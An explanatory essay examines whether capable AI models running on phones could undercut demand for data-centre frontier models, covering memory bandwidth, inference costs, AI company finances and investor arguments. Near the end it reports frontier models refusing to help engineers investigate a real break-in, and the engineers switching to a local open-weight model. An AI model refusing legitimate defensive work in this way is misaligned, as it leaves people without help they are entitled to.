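# Edge AI as a bear case for frontier-model demand: what it would take to run capable models on phones

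## How a language model answers a request, on a server and on a phone

Edge AI, also called on-device AI, means running an AI model on the user's own phone or laptop instead of on a remote server. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly send the user's words to a data centre, a building full of specialised chips, which sends back an answer. The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they expect people and firms to pay for the answers. Some investors doubt they will. Their bear case (an investor's account of how an investment could go badly) is that phones will soon run models good enough for most purposes, at no charge per use. Demand for frontier models, the most capable of their day, would then fall short of what the data centres' builders need.

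Much of the dispute is about how much memory a phone has and how fast the phone can read it. Following one request through a model shows why.

### From prompt to answer

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for combining them with a piece of text. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions, which takes weeks on a large number of chips. Using the finished model is called inference. Summarising one document takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, but the total across all requests is large. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in late 2025 that inference would account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

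Suppose a user asks for a summary of a 600-word email. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the email comes to about 800 tokens. The model processes them all together in one pass through its weights, a stage called prefill. The chip can apply each weight it fetches from memory to hundreds of tokens, so its arithmetic speed usually limits prefill.

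The model writes the summary one token at a time, in a stage called decode. It produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. A 120-word summary is about 160 tokens, so it takes about 160 passes, and each must finish before the next can begin. Every pass reads the active weights from memory again and uses them for a single token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle for much of the time. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can write. With a small model that fills 1.5 gigabytes, a phone has to move about 240 gigabytes through its processor to write those 120 words.

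To avoid working through the whole email again at every step, the model keeps its intermediate results for every token so far in a working memory called the KV cache (for "key-value"). Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the cache grows in proportion to the combined length of the prompt and answer. For Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the cache for a 4,000-token conversation takes up a little under half a gigabyte. Ma and Patterson also point to reasoning models, which generate many "thought" tokens before the first word the user sees. Each of those tokens requires another decode step, so even a short answer can require a lot of reading from memory.

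### The size of the model and the speed of the memory

Apple's basic on-device model has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them for every token. According to Deloitte, the large models of 2022 and 2023 already had between 100 billion and a trillion parameters.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Much of such a model consists of blocks of weights called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects from 256. The weights used for a given token or request are the active parameters, and they determine how much the chip must read at each step. The total number of parameters still determines how much memory the model fills, since the next token may need different experts. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and activates between 1 and 4 billion of them, depending on the request.

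A phone has two places to put all this. Flash storage is the permanent kind, which holds photos and apps and keeps its contents when the power is off; 256 gigabytes is a common size. DRAM is the fast working memory that the operating system, the open apps and any model have to share. The iPhones that run Apple's 20-billion-parameter model have 12 gigabytes of it, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Memory bandwidth is the number of gigabytes that a chip can read in a second, and here the kinds of memory are very far apart. These are the ballpark figures that Ma and Patterson give, with the memory of a data-centre chip for comparison:

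| Memory | Use | Capacity | Read speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash card | Permanent storage | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s |
| LPDDR5 module | DRAM of the type used in phones | 16 GB | 51 GB/s |
| HBM4 stack | Data-centre chips, several stacks to a chip | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s |

The middle row agrees well with measurements on real phones. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested Android phones with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and found that the main and graphics processors could read it at 57 to 60 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 data-centre chip, has eight HBM stacks, which make its memory more than 200 times as fast as the phones'. Phone makers cannot simply use HBM, because one stack draws about 40 watts, compared with 3 for the phone-type module.

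Phone makers have added a neural processing unit, or NPU, a part of the phone's chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Deloitte values it at a few dollars, or tens of dollars, per device. Recent NPUs can perform more than 15 trillion simple operations a second, roughly four times as many as the phone's graphics processor. That speed helps with prefill but does little for decode. In one set-up, Cai and colleagues measured 1,464 tokens per second in prefill on the NPU and about 23 in decode. At those rates, the phone would take about half a second to process the 800-token email and seven seconds to write the summary. The ordinary processor was usually faster for decode because the NPU had slower access to memory. An NPU's advertised operations per second are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the phone will write.

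Developers have three main ways of making a model fit:

- Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model about four times smaller, as *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) notes.
- Pruning removes weights, or leaves them unused for a given request, to make a model smaller or cheaper to run.
- Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

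All three can cost something in the quality of the answers. The bear case needs that cost to be small.

### One user or many

A data-centre chip, like a phone, is slowed during decode by having to read the model's weights. It reads much faster than a phone, but the models it serves are also much larger, often too large for a single chip. Its main advantage is that it serves many users, while a phone reads its weights for only one. When requests arrive together, the operator can batch them, so the chip reads a block of weights once and applies it to the next token of every conversation in the batch. *On Device AI* (Patel and Wisdom, 2023) gives the example of PaLM, a Google model of the time, which ran on 64 chips with 256 requests in a batch, so that each reading of the weights served 256 answers.

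Their phone specifications are out of date, but the point about sharing still holds because it follows from the number of people using the chip. The benefit of sharing is limited, though, because each conversation in a batch has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately, and a very large batch makes each user wait longer for the next token.

A phone can answer without an internet connection and without sending the user's words off the device. But it runs on a battery and has to shed its heat through a thin case, while a data centre has mains power and industrial cooling.

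Different people also pay for cloud and phone answers. In the cloud, the AI company pays for chips and electricity, either directly or through rent to a cloud provider, and recovers the money through subscriptions, fees per token or advertising. Some users pay nothing, and the company bears the cost. On a phone, the owner has already bought the processor and memory as part of the handset, and pays for the electricity when recharging the phone. Local answers are "free" in the sense that nobody bills the owner or the app's developer for each request.

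### What the revenue has to repay

Spending on data centres is now very large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 and gets $720–740 billion, with more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives matching figures for the two companies whose plans it covers, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft. The total somewhat overstates spending on AI because Amazon's share includes its retail business. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter.

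Equipment like this has to earn back its price fairly quickly. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. A server bought at the end of 2026 would have until about 2032 to pay for itself. If demand fell two years later, two-thirds of the server's useful life would remain.

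Much of the money is supposed to come from inference. Users pay an AI company for answers, and the company pays cloud providers for computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, about 80% of it from business customers who pay according to use. In the same period, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

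That is far from Deloitte's two-thirds for inference, but Deloitte's figure measures a whole industry's computing, while Anthropic's measures the spending of one fast-growing company. Anthropic's accounts matter more for the bear case because they show what inference revenue has to cover. Serving costs are about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and most of the rest is needed for the next models and other expenses. If a customer moved a dollar's worth of requests to a phone, Anthropic would lose the dollar and save at most 15 cents.

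Anthropic might not save even that, because it has promised to buy much of the computing whether or not it needs it. By November its purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Of that, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, and most customers can cut their use at short notice. Anthropic warns in its own filing that it may take on such obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*).

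You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. But the spending plans are based on much more growth, and the cloud companies can no longer pay for all the spending out of their own earnings. Fitzgerald calculates that the four largest had $62 billion in cash left after investment over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

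The Bank of England expects the large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thinks it increasingly likely that trouble in one part of the system would spread to others. The Bank thinks the commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down". If lenders came to believe that phones would take a large part of the demand, borrowing could become more expensive even while customers were still paying as before.

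In October 2026, Microsoft trimmed its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

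## The bear case: good-enough AI on the phone, free to use

The best-known statement of the bear case comes from Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management and has followed Nvidia as an investor for more than twenty years. On the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Nvidia v. Google, Scaling Laws, and the Economics of AI*, 9 December 2025), the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, asked him what could change the demand for computing. Baker called edge AI the "one really obvious bear case".

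According to a full transcript on the site Versolexis, Baker thought that in three years a phone would probably be able to run "a pruned down version" of a leading model, such as Gemini 5, Grok 4 or ChatGPT, at 30 to 60 tokens per second. "And then that's free," he added. The phone would have to be "bigger and bulkier" to hold enough DRAM, and its battery probably would not last as long. This would be a bear case only if a model with "like a 115 IQ", running at that speed, turned out to be good enough.

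MBI Deep Dives' *The "Edge AI" Bear Case*, an investment newsletter article from the following day, quotes a shorter version of Baker's remarks. It keeps the bigger phone, the three years and the word "free", but omits the battery, the speed, the IQ and every "probably". As a result, the quote reads as a firm prediction that phones will run the leading chatbots for free.

Even the full version is vague about how good the phone's model would be. Grok 4 was already on sale when Baker spoke, while Gemini 5 was two generations away. A phone running a trimmed Grok 4 in late 2028 would be using technology more than three years old, but a trimmed Gemini 5 might be much closer to the frontier. IQ is also a rough way to describe a language model. A person with an IQ of 115 is in about the top sixth of the population, which makes them bright but not necessarily expert at anything.

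Baker connected edge AI with the economic returns to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A fairly capable model on a phone is no great threat to demand for frontier models if each gain in intelligence opens up new work that customers will pay for. But if most users stop noticing the gains, the phone model only has to reach the level at which they stopped noticing. Baker had already seen some of this in his own use of the leading models, and he told O'Shaughnessy that for anyone but a true expert, "it's hard to see the progress".

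He was still bullish about AI. In the same interview he argued that the big buyers of AI chips were earning a higher return on their capital than before they increased their spending. He called edge AI the most plausible and scariest danger only after setting aside the risks that superintelligence might earn little and that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data, might stop holding. In *Is AI a Bubble?*, Baker and George (2026) discuss why he thinks the AI build-out differs from the internet bubble. He also has a financial interest in data centres, because his firm invested in Cerebras, which makes data-centre chips. He mentions the investment in a second interview with O'Shaughnessy, from May 2026, published by The Transcript Desk as *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*.

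### The argument in six steps

Baker's few sentences compress a longer argument, which needs six premises:

1. A shrunken version of a frontier model fits in a phone's memory.
2. It runs fast enough. At 30 to 60 tokens per second, the phone would write a 120-word summary in three to five seconds, several times faster than most people read.
3. Its answers are good enough that most users would not pay for better ones.
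4. Extra use costs nothing, for the phone's owner or for the developer whose app calls the model.
5. Device makers build the model in and make it the default, so people use it without having to choose it.
6. The revenue of the AI companies and their cloud providers depends on the requests that move to the phone.

A model on a phone does not have to match the best model in a data centre. *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research lab, makes this point by comparing AI with the personal computer. Between 1946 and 2009, computing per watt doubled about every year and a half, and much of the work moved from mainframes to PCs. This happened without PCs outperforming mainframes, because they became efficient enough to do what their users needed within the power limits of a personal machine. Tunguz (2026) draws the same parallel in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data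 center*. He is a venture capitalist, and such investors back the kind of start-up that builds on cheap local models.

The comparison leaves out the later growth of data centres, which continued even though personal computers were by then cheap and everywhere. By about 2013, as Baker recalled in the December interview, start-ups rented computing from the cloud and regarded buying their own servers as ridiculous.

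An app developer that pays a cloud company for every token has to charge users, limit their use or cover the bill itself. When Google announced new Android features that run on the phone, the technology analyst Ben Evans (2026) wrote, "You don't have marginal cost if your users bring their own compute." But he added that the features need so much memory and processing power that the vast majority of Android phones in use cannot run them. Making the model the default therefore does little until people replace their phones. Evans expected Apple's new version of Siri to reach a much larger share of Apple's users.

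Baker thought Apple planned to distribute AI this way, with a private model on the phone and what he called the "god models" in the cloud for harder questions. So even his bear case leaves some paid work for data centres. He did not say how much, or which requests the AI companies could least afford to lose.

### The requests most likely to move

MBI Deep Dives cites more specific figures, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman gave in August 2025, soon after the company released GPT-5. The share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Even after the increase, about three-quarters of Plus subscribers were not using these slower, more capable models on a typical day.

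MBI calls the quick requests "System 1", psychologists' name for fast, reflexive thought, and expects phones to handle them easily within a few years. It thinks "System 2" requests, which need deliberate reasoning, may be the valuable ones. OpenAI would then be more exposed than Anthropic, which MBI says concentrates almost entirely on System 2 work.

However, the number of requests that move to phones is a poor guide to the money at stake. If free users' questions moved, OpenAI would save the cost of answering them but lose the chance to show those users advertising or turn them into subscribers. MBI worries that fewer new users will have a reason to start paying if the phone's own assistant is private, free and good enough. Quick answers take much less computing than long chains of reasoning, so phones could take a large share of ChatGPT's requests, and some of its subscriptions, while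 removing a much smaller share of the data centres' work.

MBI is interested in the bear case but wary of it. It quotes Nilesh Jasani, an investor who expected in late 2023 and early 2024 that AI would move onto devices because it would be more private, faster and cheaper there. Jasani later admitted this was wrong. The new phones had modest AI features, many of which still relied on the cloud. MBI sells stock research by subscription and its author invests personally, so it has a financial incentive to attract readers and protect the author's holdings, whichever side it takes.

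### Other people who expect AI to move

Six days before Baker's interview appeared, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted on The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2422* (2025) that a phone would run AI "just fine all by itself in a few years". It might be yesterday's AI, he said, "but yesterday's AI is freaking amazing", and ten years from now, nine-year-old AI would be amazing too. MBI quotes his remarks at length.

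Huang was arguing that every country would get very good AI, including those without a frontier model, rather than warning investors. He added that the United States needed frontier AI to stay in the lead. But he granted that older models would satisfy most people, which is the bear case's premise about quality. MBI finds this notable because Nvidia's biggest customers are the cloud companies that edge AI would hurt. But Nvidia also sells hardware for running models locally. In June 2026 it announced RTX Spark, a laptop chip with 128 gigabytes of memory that can run a 120-billion-parameter model, according to DSHR's Blog's *Small Is Beautiful* (2026).

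Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, warned in a podcast interview with Prakhar Gupta around the turn of the year that the "biggest threat to a data center" would be intelligence "packed locally on a chip that's running on the device" (Benzinga, *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Threatens Data Centers*). Mukesh (2026), in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*, adds that Srinivas thought the rush to build data centres could prove misplaced if AI shifted decisively to devices. But he acknowledged that no company had yet shipped a local model that could replace those on servers, according to Particle.news' *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Is the Biggest Threat to Data Centers*.

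Perplexity's backers include Nvidia and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, so some of its investors have a large stake in data centres. But the company now also stands to gain if AI work moves onto users' own machines. By September 2026 it had launched Portable Computer, an AI agent that runs on the user's machine, is free for work done there and asks permission before sending a step to a cloud model. Perplexity developed it with Nvidia, and the first version runs on Nvidia's desktop computers and on Linux PCs with Nvidia graphics cards, but not on phones.

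The investment strategist Joachim Klement made the most dramatic version of this case in August 2026, in a piece titled "If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Using results from the Stanford group's study of local models, Klement calculated that small models did at least as well as large cloud models in 81.2% of cases, and in 98.6% of cases for ordinary chat. He put their energy and computing costs 50 to 85% lower. Klement does not sell models or devices, but as a market commentator he benefits from a striking headline.

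His evidence concerns good desktop and laptop computers. Hazy Research's example is a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times as much as the iPhones that run Apple's larger on-device model. Small models that do well on such a machine may not fit on a phone.

David Rosenthal, the retired engineer who writes DSHR's Blog, accepts Klement's conclusion and goes further. For chat, he finds it "really hard to justify spending 4-6 times as much" on a slightly better large model. He expects the "vast majority" of inference to happen locally, with data centres left to handle training and models that almost nobody can afford. He is thinking mainly of businesses. If every adult in the United States paid $20 a month for AI, the total would be less than $70 billion a year, and he estimates that AI companies need revenue of around $2 trillion by 2030 to justify their spending plans. On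 those figures, losing every consumer subscription would not decide whether they reach that target. Much more depends on whether businesses start running open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Rosenthal points to Thomson Reuters, which built an in-house model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen partly to rely less on Anthropic and other outside suppliers.

This makes the bear case larger but less dependent on phones. An engineering firm can buy a $5,000 desktop computer to run its own model without waiting for a bulkier iPhone. A phone that handles its owner's messages well may not reduce that firm's use of cloud models at all.

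Rosenthal also thinks the timing is bad for the AI companies, because they often sign contracts for computing two or three years before the data centre opens and start paying only when it does. He cites an estimate that they will owe $852 billion in 2027 and 2028, whether or not they use the capacity. Local models could therefore hurt these companies even if they aren't good enough until those bills arrive. Baker's three years end in December 2028, as does the period the estimate covers.

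### Who would lose and who would gain

MBI expects the hyperscalers, which are building in anticipation of inference revenue, to lose the most. Nvidia would suffer next, because the hyperscalers would order fewer chips. OpenAI and other companies that sell consumer subscriptions would lose paying users, and those that had promised to buy computing in advance would still owe the money.

These losses can happen separately. Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*' Alphaville blog, whom Rosenthal quotes, distinguishes small models on local machines from large open-weight models in the cloud. Anthropic loses revenue when a company replaces Claude with a large Chinese model on rented servers, but the company still needs a data centre. Kimi K3, one such model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and will not fit on an ordinary PC. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, the share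 of requests going to closed models fell from three-fifths at the start of 2026 to a quarter by September. That is bad news for the companies that sell closed models, but it is not evidence that work is leaving the cloud.

Benzinga names Apple and Qualcomm, which designs processors for many Android phones, as likely winners. App developers would also gain, since they could offer AI features without paying more for each additional user. Memory-chip makers could gain or lose. Baker's bulkier phone needs more DRAM, but a smaller build-out of data centres would need less of the expensive memory used in AI chips.

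### Baker's second thoughts

When Baker returned to the podcast in May 2026, he almost certainly said he was "less worried about an edge AI bear case than I was". His reason was that people would consume as much computing as they could get. The Transcript Desk attributes the quote to O'Shaughnessy, but it falls in the middle of Baker's own argument.

Baker had also been surprised by how much AI model revenue was going to frontier models. He had found Gemini 3.1 Pro "mind-blowing" when it came out, but by May he found it "intolerable". That is hard to reconcile with Huang's confidence in yesterday's AI, at least for a user this demanding. Baker left open whether customers would keep paying so much more for frontier tokens.

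Baker now worried most that the "bitter lesson" would stop holding. The computer scientist Richard Sutton used that phrase for the idea that adding computing power has, over time, done more for AI than human ingenuity has. Baker thought a very intelligent AI might find ways to make itself much more efficient, at least for a while, and so need less computing. That could also make it easier to fit a capable model on a phone.

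## The opposing view: demand for frontier models grows anyway

People who reject the bear case mostly agree that phones will run useful models, but they expect spending on frontier models to grow anyway because customers keep finding harder work for them. Baker had moved some way towards this view by May 2026. He said he was less worried about edge AI while discussing whether data centres in orbit would make those on the ground redundant, and he thought the world would use both. By that reasoning, phone processors would add to a scarce supply of computing.

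### What a better answer is worth

Suppose a firm uses AI to check contracts, and each missed clause costs it $500. A free model on a phone misses a clause in 5% of contracts, and a frontier model does so in 2%. Mistakes cost the firm an average of $25 per contract with the phone model and $10 with the frontier model, so the frontier model is worth up to $15 per contract. If the task is adapting a recipe and a mistake costs 50 cents, the same difference in accuracy is worth only 1.5 cents. These figures are invented, but in general a better model is worth paying for when the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the extra price.

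This may help explain why frontier models take so much of the revenue, which had surprised Baker. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model in January 2025, many people expected customers to settle for much cheaper models that were nearly as good. O'Shaughnessy asked him in May why that had not happened. According to The Transcript Desk, Baker replied in part that companies probably build prototypes with a frontier model and then often switch to something cheaper, such as an open-weight model, when the product goes into use. By then they know better which mistakes the cheaper model makes and what those mistakes cost.

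AI companies have also found a way to charge more to the customers who value quality most. Baker used to advise investors to buy the $250-a-month subscriptions to see what the best AI could do. By May he thought this no longer worked, because the companies were limiting subscribers' use and keeping the full product for business customers who pay by the token. Baker, a telecoms analyst in the 2000s, recalled that mobile phone companies grew quickly while they charged for extra minutes and stopped when everyone moved to unlimited plans. He expected metered pricing to take OpenAI and Anthropic well past $200 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. You and Bye's estimate for August was $105 billion. If growth continued at the rate of the preceding months, the two companies would reach about $200 billion at the end of the year.

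Baker's comparison also suggests how AI companies could lose requests to phones. A model on a phone is like a free unlimited plan, so customers who see a price on every request to a frontier model have a reason to run the easy ones on their phones.

The bear case also assumes that what counts as "good enough" stays roughly the same while phones catch up. A July essay in Asia Times (2026), with an image credited to Jasani's investment firm, GenInnov, likens this to the old line that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. The essay admits the line is probably apocryphal. Late adopters still use AI mainly to chat and sort files, while early adopters run several agents at once on long jobs. If the late adopters follow, the capability that phones need to match will keep rising. People might keep an older model for light work, as some keep an old phone, while still using a newer model.

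The essay also answers the comparison with mainframes and PCs. One person could own a PC, but the hardware for the newest models is "collective" because no individual and almost no company can buy a useful share of it, so somebody has to own it and rent it out. That is true of the largest models but less true of the ones Rosenthal has in mind, which a firm can run on a $5,000 desktop.

The same essay gives an example of a high-stakes job for which the most capable model was not the best one. In July, engineers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, were investigating a break-in. The frontier models they tried refused to help because the work involved real attack commands and stolen passwords, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and finished the investigation on their own machines.

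### Agents

An agent is a program that directs a model through a task with many steps, and it can call other software, check the results and try again. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks agents have proved that the data centres are worth building. His article *Agents Over Bubbles* (March 2026) describes three stages. ChatGPT, released in 2022, produced an answer in one go. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned first, which took many more tokens. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to complete programming tasks that took hours, often calling a reasoning model several times. At each stage the product needed more computing per task, and people also used it more because it was more useful.

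As a rough example, suppose an agent fixing a software bug calls its model 40 times and the model writes 2,000 tokens each time, including its reasoning. That is 80,000 tokens, 500 times as many as the 120-word email summary. At the 23 tokens per second that Cai and colleagues measured on a phone, the writing alone would take almost an hour. At 60 tokens per second, the top of Baker's range, it would take 22 minutes.

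Thompson once argued that local models were Apple's opportunity. He now thinks that reasoning "blew a significant hole in the local inference case", partly because of speed but mainly because of memory. He says reasoning models need "exponentially more" memory for their longer contexts. That overstates the growth, since the KV cache grows only in proportion to the text, but even proportional growth is a problem for a phone. An agent reading through a company's code could easily reach 100,000 tokens, and at that length even the small Llama 3.2-3B would need more than 11 gigabytes for an uncompressed cache. The iPhones that run Apple's larger model have 12 gigabytes of memory in total.

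Thompson sees "no scenario" in which phones or laptops run reasoning models remotely competitive with the cloud's in the foreseeable future. But Baker's bear case only requires on-device models to satisfy most users, and Thompson partly concedes that they might. He thinks that most people do not want to pay for AI, that OpenAI was never going to turn more than a small percentage of consumers into subscribers, and that Apple will be fine with "good enough" if consumers don't care much about agents.

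This doesn't worry Thompson because he expects the money to come from companies, which pay for software that makes their employees more productive. In March, Microsoft announced a new package for businesses at $99 per employee per month, twice the price of its previous top package. It justified the increase with Copilot Cowork, an agent based on Anthropic's. Microsoft had wanted to treat models as interchangeable, so Thompson takes the new product as an admission that an agent works best when the same company develops the model and its harness, the software that directs it. A phone maker that licenses or downloads a good model would still have to build a harness to match.

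Agents also make demand depend less on the number of users. One person can run many agents, so a fairly small group of heavy users can keep many chips busy. According to Asia Times, more than 375 large cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the past year. A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 every second, roughly what 500 phones would write if they ran nonstop at Baker's top speed. This comparison somewhat overstates the cloud's workload, because much of that trillion is text that the models read, and reading is faster than writing. None of these customers would need to change anything if a billion people moved their quick questions to their phones.

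Thompson took the idea further in May in Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), which separates "answer inference", where a person is waiting for a reply, from "agentic inference", where computers do work on instructions from other computers. He expects the market for answer inference to be relatively small and the agentic market to be by far the largest, because neither the number of people nor their time would limit it.

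This is a forecast about agents that can work without supervision. Thompson himself describes the agents of May 2026 as "fancy answer inference", with a person still setting the task and checking the work. He also argues that the system can be slow if nobody is waiting for it. An agent working overnight needs a lot of memory for its records, but that memory can be ordinary DRAM instead of expensive HBM, and the processors need not be the latest. He concludes that demand for computing could soar while Nvidia finds it harder to charge a premium for speed.

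Even on its charger, a phone lacks the memory capacity for an overnight job, though its slow memory would be less of a problem. Much of what Thompson's agents need also sits in company databases and logs. A desktop computer is a more plausible rival, and Perplexity's Portable Computer is an early attempt at one.

Buyers still want speed, which for now gives cloud providers a second thing to sell that a phone cannot match. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported in May that AI companies were selling the same models in fast, priority, standard and batch versions, and that customers' spending showed they wanted fast tokens. OpenAI was prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing from Cerebras, whose chips are built for speed.

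Deloitte came to a similar view of demand before agents took off. It forecast that almost all AI computing in 2026 would take place in data centres or on companies' own servers, because the NPUs in phones and PCs could manage only simple requests such as summarising an email. It cites an Nvidia estimate that long reasoning uses more than 100 times as much computing as a simple request. Deloitte also expected demand for computing to grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030, but its source is an article about the electricity needed to train frontier models, which is weak evidence about inference.

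Deloitte's spending forecast was, if anything, too low. It expected global investment in AI data centres to reach $400–450 billion in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now plan to spend $720–740 billion, though not all of it on AI. Deloitte did acknowledge that long reasoning is overkill for "the vast majority of consumer use cases". It also thought that vendors and businesses were not yet prioritising the savings from splitting work between devices and the cloud, because they were in a "land-rush phase".

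### When a lower price raises the bill

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine burned less coal for the same work, so steam power became worth using in many more places. Economists call this added use the rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the savings. Similarly, cheaper AI tokens could lead customers to spend more on them in total.

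Whether lower token prices raise total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A firm that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million pays $1,000. If the price halves to $5 and the firm uses 150 million tokens, its bill falls to $750. If it finds enough new uses to need 300 million, the bill rises to $1,500. The bill stays at $1,000 if the firm uses 200 million, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

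Let P be the price, Q the quantity and e the elasticity. If Q = k × P^(−e), where k is a constant, then spending is P × Q = k × P^(1−e). When e is above 1, spending rises as the price falls.

Baker's example of a rebound is DeepSeek. AI shares fell sharply a week after the company published its paper, because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips. By then, according to The Transcript Desk, prices for AI chips in Amazon's Asian data centres had already doubled, and American rental prices started to rise a few days later. But Baker attributes the surge to reasoning models using much more computing for each answer. Since DeepSeek brought in lower prices and heavier computing use at the same time, the episode cannot show how much customers were responding to the price.

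The same difficulty applies to the bills of 2026. The July essay in Asia Times describes prices per token falling while customers' total bills rise, "even for the identical activities". Those bills are rising because the model uses more tokens for the same work, not because customers have found new uses for cheap tokens. Customers have begun to object, and by late May the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) was writing of "the great AI cost panic of 2026" in *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*. If businesses are now looking for savings, Deloitte's land rush may be giving way to a market where splitting the work makes sense.

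The Jevons argument has a more basic problem when applied to edge AI. The extra steam engines Jevons described still burned coal, so mine owners gained from them, but extra tokens generated on a phone use nothing that a cloud company sells. If the price is zero, spending is also zero no matter how many tokens people use.

Suppose someone sends 100 requests a month to a cloud model at 10 cents each, then gets a phone that can handle 70 of them. Because local answers are free, the owner starts making 400 requests a month. The phone handles 350 and the cloud handles 50. Use of AI has quadrupled, but the cloud company's revenue has halved from $10 to $5. To get back to $10, the company needs another 50 requests a month that are too hard for the phone.

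AI on phones could increase demand for cloud AI. Someone who gets used to asking the phone for help with small things may start to hand over larger ones, which the phone's assistant may pass on to a cloud model. Economists would then call local and cloud AI complements, like printers and ink, instead of substitutes. Baker believes the world will consume all the computing it can get. For that to be true, either the two must be complements or other demand must grow fast enough to make up for any work that moves to phones. DeepSeek and the rising bills don't show whether local and cloud AI are complements, because in both cases the extra work still went to data centres.

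### An investor who changed his mind

Investors have heard before that AI is about to move to devices. Jasani, who runs GenInnov from Singapore, found the case "clean and compelling" until the phones of 2024 disappointed him. In the retraction that MBI Deep Dives quotes, he wrote that Apple's iPhone 16 and Samsung's latest Galaxy worked much like phones from a few years earlier. Their new features were often limited to better autocorrect, image editing and dictation, and the iPhone sent harder commands to ChatGPT.

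On-device AI was no better on laptops. MBI describes buying an "AI PC" from a salesman who wrongly insisted that conversations with Microsoft's Copilot stayed on the machine. At the start of 2026, Android Authority (2026) still reported that the most transformative AI tools ran in the cloud and that enthusiasts saw powerful NPUs as expensive overkill.

MBI asks whether this was only a "timing mismatch", and there is some support for that. Jasani was judging phones from 2024, and Apple's larger on-device model now has 20 billion parameters. State of AI, which publishes an annual review of the field, had predicted that Apple's research would speed up on-device AI. It marked the prediction as a miss because Apple's research had not driven the trend, although on-device AI had gained momentum. The reviewers also admitted that they had underestimated how much a good assistant depends on having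 a very large model to rent or distil from. If they are right, better phone models will need frontier models, at least during training.

"Too early" is also an excuse that people can use indefinitely. MBI remarks that most bear cases never go away and come back when share prices fall. Baker's is easier to test than most because he put a date on it. His prediction is about 2028, so the disappointing phones of 2024 don't refute it.

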